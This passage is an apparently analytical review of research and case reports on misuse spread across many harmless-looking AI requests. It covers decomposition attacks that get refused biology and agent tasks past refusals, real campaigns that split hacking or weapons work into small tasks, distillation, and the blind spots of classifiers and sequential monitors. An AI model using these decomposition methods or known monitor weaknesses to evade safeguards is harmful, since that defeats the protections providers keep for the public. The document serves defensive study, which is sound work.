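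The method also worked, less reliably, on personal information. For one invented user of Claude Opus 4.6, a program tried to identify which facts, such as a health condition, were in the model's stored memories. It detected 64% of the facts that were there, but wrongly reported about 32% of those that were not. A language model that looked for any mention of the facts detected 8%.

The experiments give no direct evidence that a model's harmless replies reveal dangerous knowledge it learned in training, because such knowledge differs in important ways from a secret in the prompt. The model had an explicit instruction to protect one value, and the researchers knew how many digits it had and could practise on the same model with thousands of secrets of their own. Knowledge of how to carry out a complicated task has no fixed length or short list of possible values, and no single instruction marks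 it as secret. Fairoze and colleagues also did not test whether giving all replies the same length would reduce the leak.

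## Experiments that combine many harmless-looking replies

An experiment can show that harmless-looking replies add up to help with a dangerous task only if the weak model can't do the task alone, the strong model refuses to do it, and the two together succeed. Suppose a student wants an essay and asks her tutor a series of smaller questions instead of asking for the whole thing. If she could have written the essay herself, she didn't need the tutor's answers. If the tutor would have written it on request, she had no reason to split up the request. If she still can't produce the essay with the answers, they didn't give her enough help.

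*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate that someone can misuse two models together when neither is much use alone. On a programming task with a harmful purpose, Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never did, because it refused. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, although Claude received only harmless requests. The 3.3% comes from a control in which Llama also did Claude's share of the work, so most of the gain came from Claude's ability and very little from splitting the task.

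The gain depended on which weak model was used. Mixtral 8x7B scored 25% alone and between 24% and 31% with a Claude model. The scoring was also rough, since Claude 3 Opus generated the 300 test cases and GPT-4 judged the results. Having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much.

### Fifty questions out of thousands

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that existing tests could not measure uplift because either strong models did not refuse the questions or weak models could already answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the test that Glukhov and colleagues had used. Newer models also did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published.

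Brown and colleagues therefore built their own test. GPT-4.1 wrote about 4,800 multiple-choice questions on the subjects that WMDP covers, but with a more clearly harmful purpose. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which three capable and willing models agreed on the answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four out of five runs. That left 50 questions in biology, about 1% of the original 4,800. An appendix instead reports 7,500 original questions in three batches, which would make it about 0.7%.

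The last filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. If the two weak models had guessed at random among the four options, several hundred questions would have remained, so the models must often have been able to pick the right answer, from knowledge or from clues in the options. For most of these questions, Claude's refusal withheld little from anyone who had a weak model.

Using agreement among models as the answer key takes less work than having an expert write one, but if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all make the same mistake, it becomes the right answer in the key. The difficulty filter could then concentrate such errors, because a weak model that gives the true answer appears to fail. If 2% of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, those roughly 25 questions could fill half of the final set.

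Some evidence suggests the problem is smaller than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the vote, matched the key on about 80% of the questions in some conditions. Across ten models, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for scores on WMDP's biology questions. Neither result rules out mistakes that all capable models share.

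### Asked directly and in pieces

Brown and colleagues define uplift as a difference between two success rates on the same tasks:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

The researchers allowed twelve requests to the strong model per question and repeated each test five times. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which by itself did little better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The ranges cover two versions of decomposition, an established one and an improved one.

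| Strong model | Asked directly | By decomposition | Gain over asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3–50.6 | 44–49 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6–46.0 | 39–43 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.8–65.6 | 38–51 points |
| o3 | 31.3 | 52.0–68.8 | 21–38 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 68.4–74.0 | 26–32 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 79.3–82.0 | 15–17 points |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2–82.0 | 4 points |

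Decomposition added most where the model refused most. GPT-5 scored 1.3% on direct requests because it declined nearly all of them, which left a great deal for decomposition to recover. OpenAI's o3-mini answered most questions on request, so splitting them gained almost nothing. (The score for o3 is puzzling, because Brown and colleagues also report that it refused more than 90% of the questions, and a model that does so cannot get 31% of them right.)

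The gains in the last column are larger than the uplift because they count refusals as wrong answers. A person whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess, and will be right a quarter of the time. GPT-5 provided an uplift of roughly 20 to 26 points over that 25% baseline. A stricter baseline is the weak model's score when it split the questions and answered the pieces itself, which was between 28% and 33%. Compared with that, GPT-5 added about 12 to 23 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 8 to 18.

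Refusals also limited how well decomposition worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of the smaller questions and GPT-5 only 48%, so many of the questions did not look harmless enough to avoid refusal. The models that refused most had the lowest scores in the table even after decomposition. Still, decomposition worked far better on GPT-5 than conventional jailbreaks, none of which exceeded 19%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, some conventional jailbreaks did better than decomposition.

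On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model did not refuse, decomposition was less accurate than asking directly. The weak model has to choose the smaller questions and then combine the answers, and it can make mistakes at either step. Because decomposition lowered accuracy here, the gains on refused questions probably came from information in the strong model's replies rather than merely from the extra effort spent on each question.

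Fifty questions are too few for fine comparisons. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points in each direction if the questions are a sample of all those the test might have included. The paper's margins of about two points are too narrow to include this uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), random sets of 50 questions from a large general test could reliably rank two models only if their scores differed by about six points. GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to at least 45% is far larger than this uncertainty, but its five-point difference between the two versions of decomposition is not.

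A smaller test of 15 cybersecurity questions also found some uplift, though less than in biology, partly because the models refused fewer of the questions to begin with.

### The choice of weak model

The uplift depends heavily on which weak model the attacker has. Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer, but a determined attacker could use a better model. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger models that anyone can download, and allowed six smaller questions for each original one.

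Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone, more than the smaller Qwen model did with GPT-5's help. Adding GPT-5 raised its score to 78%, and adding a Gemini 2.5 model raised it to 88%. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, but Gemini added 12 points. The other two models, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, gained 33 points or more with Gemini. Both had refused some of the direct requests, so their unaided scores understate how many questions they could have answered.

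The 50 questions were therefore hard for the two weak models used as filters, but not for every model without effective safeguards. Someone with Qwen3-235B would have gained nothing measurable from GPT-5 on this test. Open models have since improved, which probably reduces the uplift on these questions further.

However, strong models may still provide uplift. As long as the best models lead, there will be tasks that only they can do, and testers will have to find new ones each time the open models catch up. Brown and colleagues also note that a strong model can help an attacker in ways other than supplying knowledge. A company's service may run a hundred times faster than the attacker's own computer, or offer tools and data the attacker lacks. Their experiment did not measure these advantages.

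### Detecting the pieces

If the smaller questions were easy to recognise, a provider could block them one at a time. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, could recognise them. They scored it by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen unsafe request above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

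Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the smaller questions and 0.71 on conventional attempts to get past safeguards. The researchers then trained the filter on a fifth of the requests that the attack produced, an advantage that a real provider would rarely have. Its score rose to 0.76 on the smaller questions and 0.89 on the conventional attempts.

The comparison was demanding because both kinds of request were about similarly sensitive subjects. The "unsafe" requests came from splitting the refused questions, and the "safe" ones came from splitting WMDP questions. The test therefore resembles a provider's task of separating the pieces of a dangerous question from the questions of biology students and researchers more closely than the task of separating them from everyday requests, which might be easier for a filter.

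The labels also depend on where a request came from, not on its content. A piece of a dangerous question may be a textbook question that a student could ask in the same words. No amount of training will let a filter that reads only that piece classify it correctly for both the student and the attacker.

A user-level monitor has more evidence than one that judges each request alone. Brown and colleagues built one that gave each request a suspicion score, then showed up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests together to a second model, which decided whether the user was trying to cause harm. Judging users instead of single requests raised the performance score only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the second model was the trained version of Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was the larger Llama 3 70B.

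Showing a model the requests together therefore helped mainly when it was capable enough to connect them. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors given the whole history also did better on split tasks than those given one message at a time.

A score of 0.86 can still mean many false alarms. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, between 81% and 87% of the monitor's flags were wrong, depending on the test condition. Brown and colleagues call this a false positive rate, which normally means the share of harmless users who get flagged, but each of their figures equals 100% minus the share of flags that were right. At 81%, a provider that blocked 100 flagged accounts would stop 19 harmful users and lock out 81 harmless ones.

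That proportion would be worse if harmful users were rarer than in the test, as they presumably are on a popular service. The researchers also built each simulated user's history by drawing up to 400 requests at random from their collections. A real person's requests follow from one another, which could give a monitor more clues. The monitor also needs to know that all the requests came from the same person.

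### Agents that carry out tasks

Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows, but an agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out a task, can cause harm without explaining anything. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) extended the test to agents with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with its own databases, code repositories, file storage and chat system.

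The tasks fall into eight categories, and nearly half involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each with a harmful goal that takes several dependent steps. Software then filled in the details, GPT-4o wrote the instructions, and the researchers reviewed every task. An attempt counted as a full success only if it passed all the checks for that task. About three quarters of the checks followed fixed rules, such as whether a particular record had changed. GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part, and in a sample of 150 it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time.

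Seven agents attempted each task twice, once as a single instruction and once as a series of smaller ones, usually about six. In the split version, the agent saw each instruction without the earlier ones, and a task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents (range) | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
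| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The six agents in the first row include recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the weakness extends beyond the older models that Brown and colleagues tested. Most of the remaining failures in the split version were mistakes in operating the software, and refusals made up at most about a third of any agent's failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading through the attempts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. They ran the largest models only once to save money.

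Three safety filters, none of which had helped to create the tasks, classed about 97% of the individual instructions as harmless when shown each one separately. The researchers judged 150 instructions themselves and agreed with the filters at least 94% of the time. The 3% or so that the filters flagged were not false alarms in the usual sense, because the instructions were parts of harmful tasks, and a task with six instructions gives a filter six chances to catch it. If those chances were independent, a filter that flagged 3% of instructions would flag at least one in about 17% of such tasks. That is higher than the refusal rate of any of the seven agents on the split tasks, but most of the tasks would still get through.

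The control with Llama 3.1 8B tests whether the tasks are too hard for a weak model. The model refused none of the tasks but also completed none, and it passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. However, it attempted only whole tasks, and it might have completed some of the simpler parts of a split task. Without a test of the weak model on those parts, one cannot tell how much of the success came from the strong agents' ability and how much from splitting the tasks into easier steps.

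Qwen3-Coder-30B fully succeeded in about 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse and about 33% of the split tasks it did not refuse. Refusals cannot explain this difference, which suggests that easier steps matter. Splitting a task can therefore raise an agent's success even when the model does not refuse. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, splitting lowered accuracy on the questions that strong models answered without refusing.

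GPT-4o, a capable commercial model, also did the splitting, so the experiment does not show that a person with only a weak model could have prepared the instructions. Brown and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring their weak model to ask the questions and combine the answers.

### From right answers to practical harm

The biology experiment gave the weak model a list of possible answers, which somebody attempting a real project would not have. The difficulty filter probably removed most questions whose options gave the answer away, like those *Deep Ignorance* identified in WMDP, since a weak model could have used such clues to answer them.

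Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for a non-expert. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead recommends measuring uplift with human users. The two largest sets of results from people lead to different conclusions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). In five of the eight problem sets, people selected answers from a list.

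By contrast, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong details. Over the eight weeks, they became less confident that the models were helping.

The two studies used different tasks and different people, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of practical work, but it does give a reason to doubt that a 20-point gain on a multiple-choice test would mean a similar gain in the laboratory. A weak model may also use help differently from the way people do. In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer.

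Cybersecurity and office fraud are different because the work happens on a computer. DecompBench comes closer to practical execution than any question-and-answer test, since an agent has to change the records or move the files. But the workplace was simulated, and nobody in it was trying to detect or stop the intrusion.

### How this bears on output limits

These experiments show that a provider cannot make a model safe by checking that each reply is harmless. None of them limited the length of replies, so they do not show how well the combinations would work if the replies were short.

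The closest thing to a length limit was accidental. Jones and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of one test because Claude's answers were too long for them to process. Shorter answers might have been more useful to these models, so a cap on length will not always hinder a weak model that has to read and combine replies.

For the 50 biology questions, the counting bound gives no evidence that moderate length caps would help. Choosing among four options takes two bits, and twelve ordinary replies of 100 tokens each would carry roughly 1,800 to 3,600 bits, so nearly all of that information could be irrelevant without affecting the result. A weak model might still fail to get the two bits it needs. In the experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, ten yes-or-no answers added only about two percentage points, though on harmless problems.

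The evidence on the number of replies is a little more direct. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy increased with the number of smaller questions when Mixtral 8x22B was the weak model and GPT-4.1 the strong one. A quota on replies should therefore reduce what decomposition can achieve. But the main results needed no more than twelve requests per question, and the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues sent nearly twice that many prompts a day. A quota strict enough to interfere with a single question would also cut off an ordinary user partway through the day.

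Researchers could test the effect of length directly by repeating the biology experiment under several caps. Fifty questions would be enough to detect a cap that removed most of the uplift. Detecting a five-point difference between two caps would take roughly a thousand questions, which would require generating about 100,000 candidates at a survival rate of 1%.

A cap on reply length would not prevent most of the harm an agent could do, because that harm comes from its actions. For example, an agent can alter a payment record and reply with just "done". To restrict such an agent, a provider or employer would have to limit what it may read, change and send.

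## Case reports of misuse spread over many requests

People outside the laboratory have also spread harmful projects over many ordinary-looking requests. Most public information about these cases comes from OpenAI and Anthropic's reports on accounts they have banned, and the rest comes from police and journalists. None of the cases tests a cap on reply length, because nobody varied it. But the kind of help people asked for gives some idea of whether shorter replies would have hindered them.

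Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, but nobody knows how many it missed. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns of behaviour, not isolated exchanges, so it probably notices long projects more often than single well-chosen questions. In February 2026, OpenAI added that people may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each company can end up seeing only part of the activity.

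The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that the companies would lose even this view of misuse within a year, as malicious users started running models on their own computers. Some have done so, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still reporting new cases in September 2026.

### Questions with short answers

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, fatally shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion injured seven people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Police then reviewed his questions to ChatGPT. According to the sheriff, quoted in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, Livelsberger asked about the amount of explosives he would need, where to buy fireworks, and how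 to buy a phone without identifying himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he also asked about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Tom's Hardware described a long list of questions, asked over about an hour.

Most of these questions have short answers. Whether fireworks are legal in a state is a yes-or-no question, and a quantity or a shop's name takes a few words. Under a one-sentence limit, the replies could still have included most of these facts. The limit might even have removed the warnings against harmful or illegal activity that, according to OpenAI, came with the replies.

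The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game changer", while OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given only information already available online. Both may be right, since a chatbot can save time even when it reveals nothing new. Neither McMahill nor OpenAI compared what Livelsberger learned from ChatGPT with what he could have found by searching or already knew as a soldier. When police described his questions to ChatGPT, investigators did not yet know what had set off the explosion, so they could not trace it to any particular reply.

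### Routine writing and conversation

A model can also help with a fraud by doing ordinary work. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes users who invented job applicants and had ChatGPT write their CVs, cover letters and online profiles, often tailored to a particular vacancy. They also invented people as references. They apparently used ChatGPT to answer interview questions and, once hired, to write code, message colleagues and make up excuses for avoiding video calls.

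OpenAI banned dozens of accounts but did not say how many requests they made. It noted that the activity resembled a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, in which workers fraudulently get jobs at Western companies to earn money for the state. OpenAI did not explain what first drew its attention to the accounts, and it could see too little of the operation to assess the damage. In June 2025, it reported banning more accounts for what appeared to be several similar campaigns.

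A search engine can find a sample cover letter, but the model could write one for every vacancy and then do part of the job. This saves labour without revealing any forbidden answer, so a leakage measure would not detect the harm. A 100-token cap would have made the longer documents tedious to produce, for honest applicants as well as these users, but many interview answers and messages to colleagues would have fitted within it.

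In a larger fraud, even the main output consisted of short messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that promised human company but supplied mostly chatbots. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 victims, an average of at most about 94 messages each.

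The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. Dating messages are usually brief, so a length cap would have changed little. A limit on the total number of messages would have hindered the operators more, though they spread their traffic over many throwaway accounts.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to write social media posts and for chores such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets. They also had it edit internal work reports that revealed some of the operation's security precautions. This information was in the users' messages to the model, so a monitor could have read it even if the replies had been short.

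### An espionage campaign in small tasks

The best-documented case of real attackers splitting a harmful task across many requests dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

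The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which carried them out with software tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step.

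Claude mainly added speed and labour. The operators relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools that they could have found with a web search, but Claude could run them against many targets at once. It also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.) Several requests per second is a few hundred a minute, far below even OpenAI's lowest rate limit for GPT-6 Astra. A rate limit meant to stop such a campaign would have to be much stricter than the limits companies now use to manage demand.

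Limiting the length of Claude's explanations would probably not have stopped the attackers. Anthropic observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text, because it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. A cap that also covered the commands and code Claude wrote might have slowed the work, but it would have slowed honest programmers too. An agent can also often divide a long command into shorter ones.

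The number of requests eventually helped the defenders, because the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. This gives some support to the idea that forcing people to make more requests makes them easier to catch, but the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

### Split work in later reports

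Anthropic's 2026 report describes an Iranian user with free accounts who built surveillance software and fake login pages, partly through web-development requests that were individually harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. This matches the laboratory results on decomposition, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the divided work.

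A group in Yemen split its work on guided weapons across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers, and safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic noted that the people in this and three similar weapons cases already had expertise and access to hardware. A beginner might have got less from the same replies.

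Some requests contain almost nothing that a filter could recognise as misuse. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write emails asking for prices, as part of an effort to get around European trade controls. Anthropic called each request "individually mundane". A price enquiry is a few sentences long, so a moderate length cap would not have interfered with it either.

A user in China had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system and refine it over many drafts. At 400 words a page, a single draft of that length in English would need more than 1,000 replies if each were capped at 75 words. Such a cap would have seriously inconvenienced this user, as it would anyone writing a long report.

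Two biology cases suggest that the number of messages is a poor guide to uplift. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters kept this work on its weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Another user got a complete grant application for research on a different family of viruses, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour with the much stronger Claude Opus 5. The filters allowed this work because it was explicitly about weakening the virus. Anthropic did not claim either researcher intended harm.

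In a third biology case, a platform for researchers sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. A platform could get around one company's output limit in the same way.

Anthropic described its cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. The cases show what determined users attempted, but not how common such attempts are or how often they succeed.

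### Training on a rival's replies

The largest known collections of individually harmless replies were gathered to train other models. This practice, called distillation, is legal, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company's September report contained further accusations and much higher counts.

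| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The cases differ in period and in how the companies used Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up training data it had already collected.

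A typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might send. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts together sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. It traced the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms.

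The average account in the February campaigns had about 670 exchanges. A novice in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who sent 23 prompts a day, would have reached that number in a month. Alibaba's accounts were busier, with up to about 860 exchanges each on the peak day. A quota of 100 exchanges a day per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. That would have been harder but perhaps still possible, since Anthropic had already found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

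### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until August and September 2025.

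China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At talks in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard practice and were open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

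Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, many of them Chinese research papers that openly described the practice. For instance, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Counts of exchanges do not measure how much the replies improved any model. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these developers and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

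### Output limits and distillation

Shorter replies would plausibly have mattered more for distillation than for the Las Vegas questions or the dating apps, because the developers wanted the text itself. If every reply were half as long, a developer would need twice as many requests to collect the same amount of text, which would cost more and be easier to notice. But even a small collection can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

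Some uses need very little text. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide a training signal for another model. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so limiting responses to one sentence would not affect the grading.

OpenAI and Anthropic already limit output by withholding their models' full reasoning from users, and several of the campaigns tried to recover it. Anthropic reported that one developer tried more than 12,000 requests for this purpose, and that the vast majority failed but the developer then used the methods that worked on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort that began in July 2026, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that it involved more than 15,000 accounts.

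These efforts suggest that the people collecting the hidden reasoning valued it highly, and that hiding it at least made them work harder to get it. Neither company measured how much less a rival model learns from answers without the reasoning.

The three US agencies also recommended subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, which would make the text less useful for training without making it shorter. If a provider suspected the wrong customer, someone who had paid for accurate answers would get altered ones and might not notice.

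## Monitoring and risk assessment across many requests

A provider that caps requests per account also needs identity checks and bans, because one person can open several accounts. It has to detect misuse before it can ban anyone.

### Caps, identity checks and bans

A request cap, like any limit on output per day, mostly delays a patient user. A lifetime cap could stop that person, but it would also drive away nearly every regular customer. Caps are more effective against misuse that depends on volume, such as the dating-app fraud.

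Providers also watch for repeated problems. When a filter keeps blocking a user's requests, the provider can send a warning, reduce the user's access for a while or ban the account, according to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the GPT-4 era. SC Media reports that OpenAI considers severity and repeat behaviour when it enforces its rules, and may send an unsafe prompt to a less capable model instead of blocking it. Rerouting resembles an output limit, but the user gets a normal-length reply from a weaker model.

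A ban achieves little if the user can return under another name. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that developers verify customers' identities and check them against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Honest users lose some privacy through such checks, and also through monitoring, because a provider can compare requests only if it keeps them. Clifford notes that a company can study broad patterns of misuse without its staff examining individuals' data. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

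### Judging a reply together with its request

A filter that reads only replies has little information for judging short ones. "The second one" could be advice about paint or about explosives, depending on the question. Tight length caps would make this problem more common.

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one filter for requests and another for replies. The company trained both on artificial examples based on a written set of rules about dangerous weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of a reply against the conversation so far as the model writes it.

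This improved protection but used 50% more computing power than the separate filters. The researchers then added a less computationally demanding first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It passed on about 5.5% of the traffic.

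Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by paying people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They recorded a serious weakness if a method worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Test requests | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused |
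|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the differences in protection are less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final version were only as strong as the two-stage one, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 requests, and one or none about half the time. The payment rules and questions also differed between rounds of testing.

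A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system blocks about one request in 2,000. Harmless scientific requests may make up a disproportionate share of those refusals, since the probe flagged them more often than the larger classifiers did.

The same approach works for cybersecurity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity at every token. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages from agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It slowed the service by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed an extra graphics processor. The researchers set both monitors to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, which could mean many false alarms on a busy service.

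These systems evaluate one conversation or session at a time. They can detect a short reply whose meaning depends on its question, but they do not combine evidence from conversations that a user keeps separate.

### Reading requests in sequence

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed "lightweight sequential monitors", which reread a user's accumulated requests after each new message and estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. They tested the monitors on DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks already split into harmless-looking steps. A flag counted as a success if it came at or before the step that made the harm achievable, so a monitor could get full credit for flagging the first message.

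*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from October 2026, retested this approach with a stricter timing rule. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts cover split tasks and prompt injection, in which an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email.

A flag is timely only if it falls within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it passes on stolen data. A flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 is too late because nobody can take the data back. The typical window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections.

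The table shows the percentage of harmful transcripts that each of five monitors flagged, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts. All five monitors used the same mid-sized open model. A dash means no setting met the limit.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks, any time | Split tasks, in time | Injections, any time | Injections, in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
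| Whole history, for the purpose of the tasks together | 95.6 | 16.6 | – | – |
| Whole history, for the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Suspicious quotations taken from the history | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |
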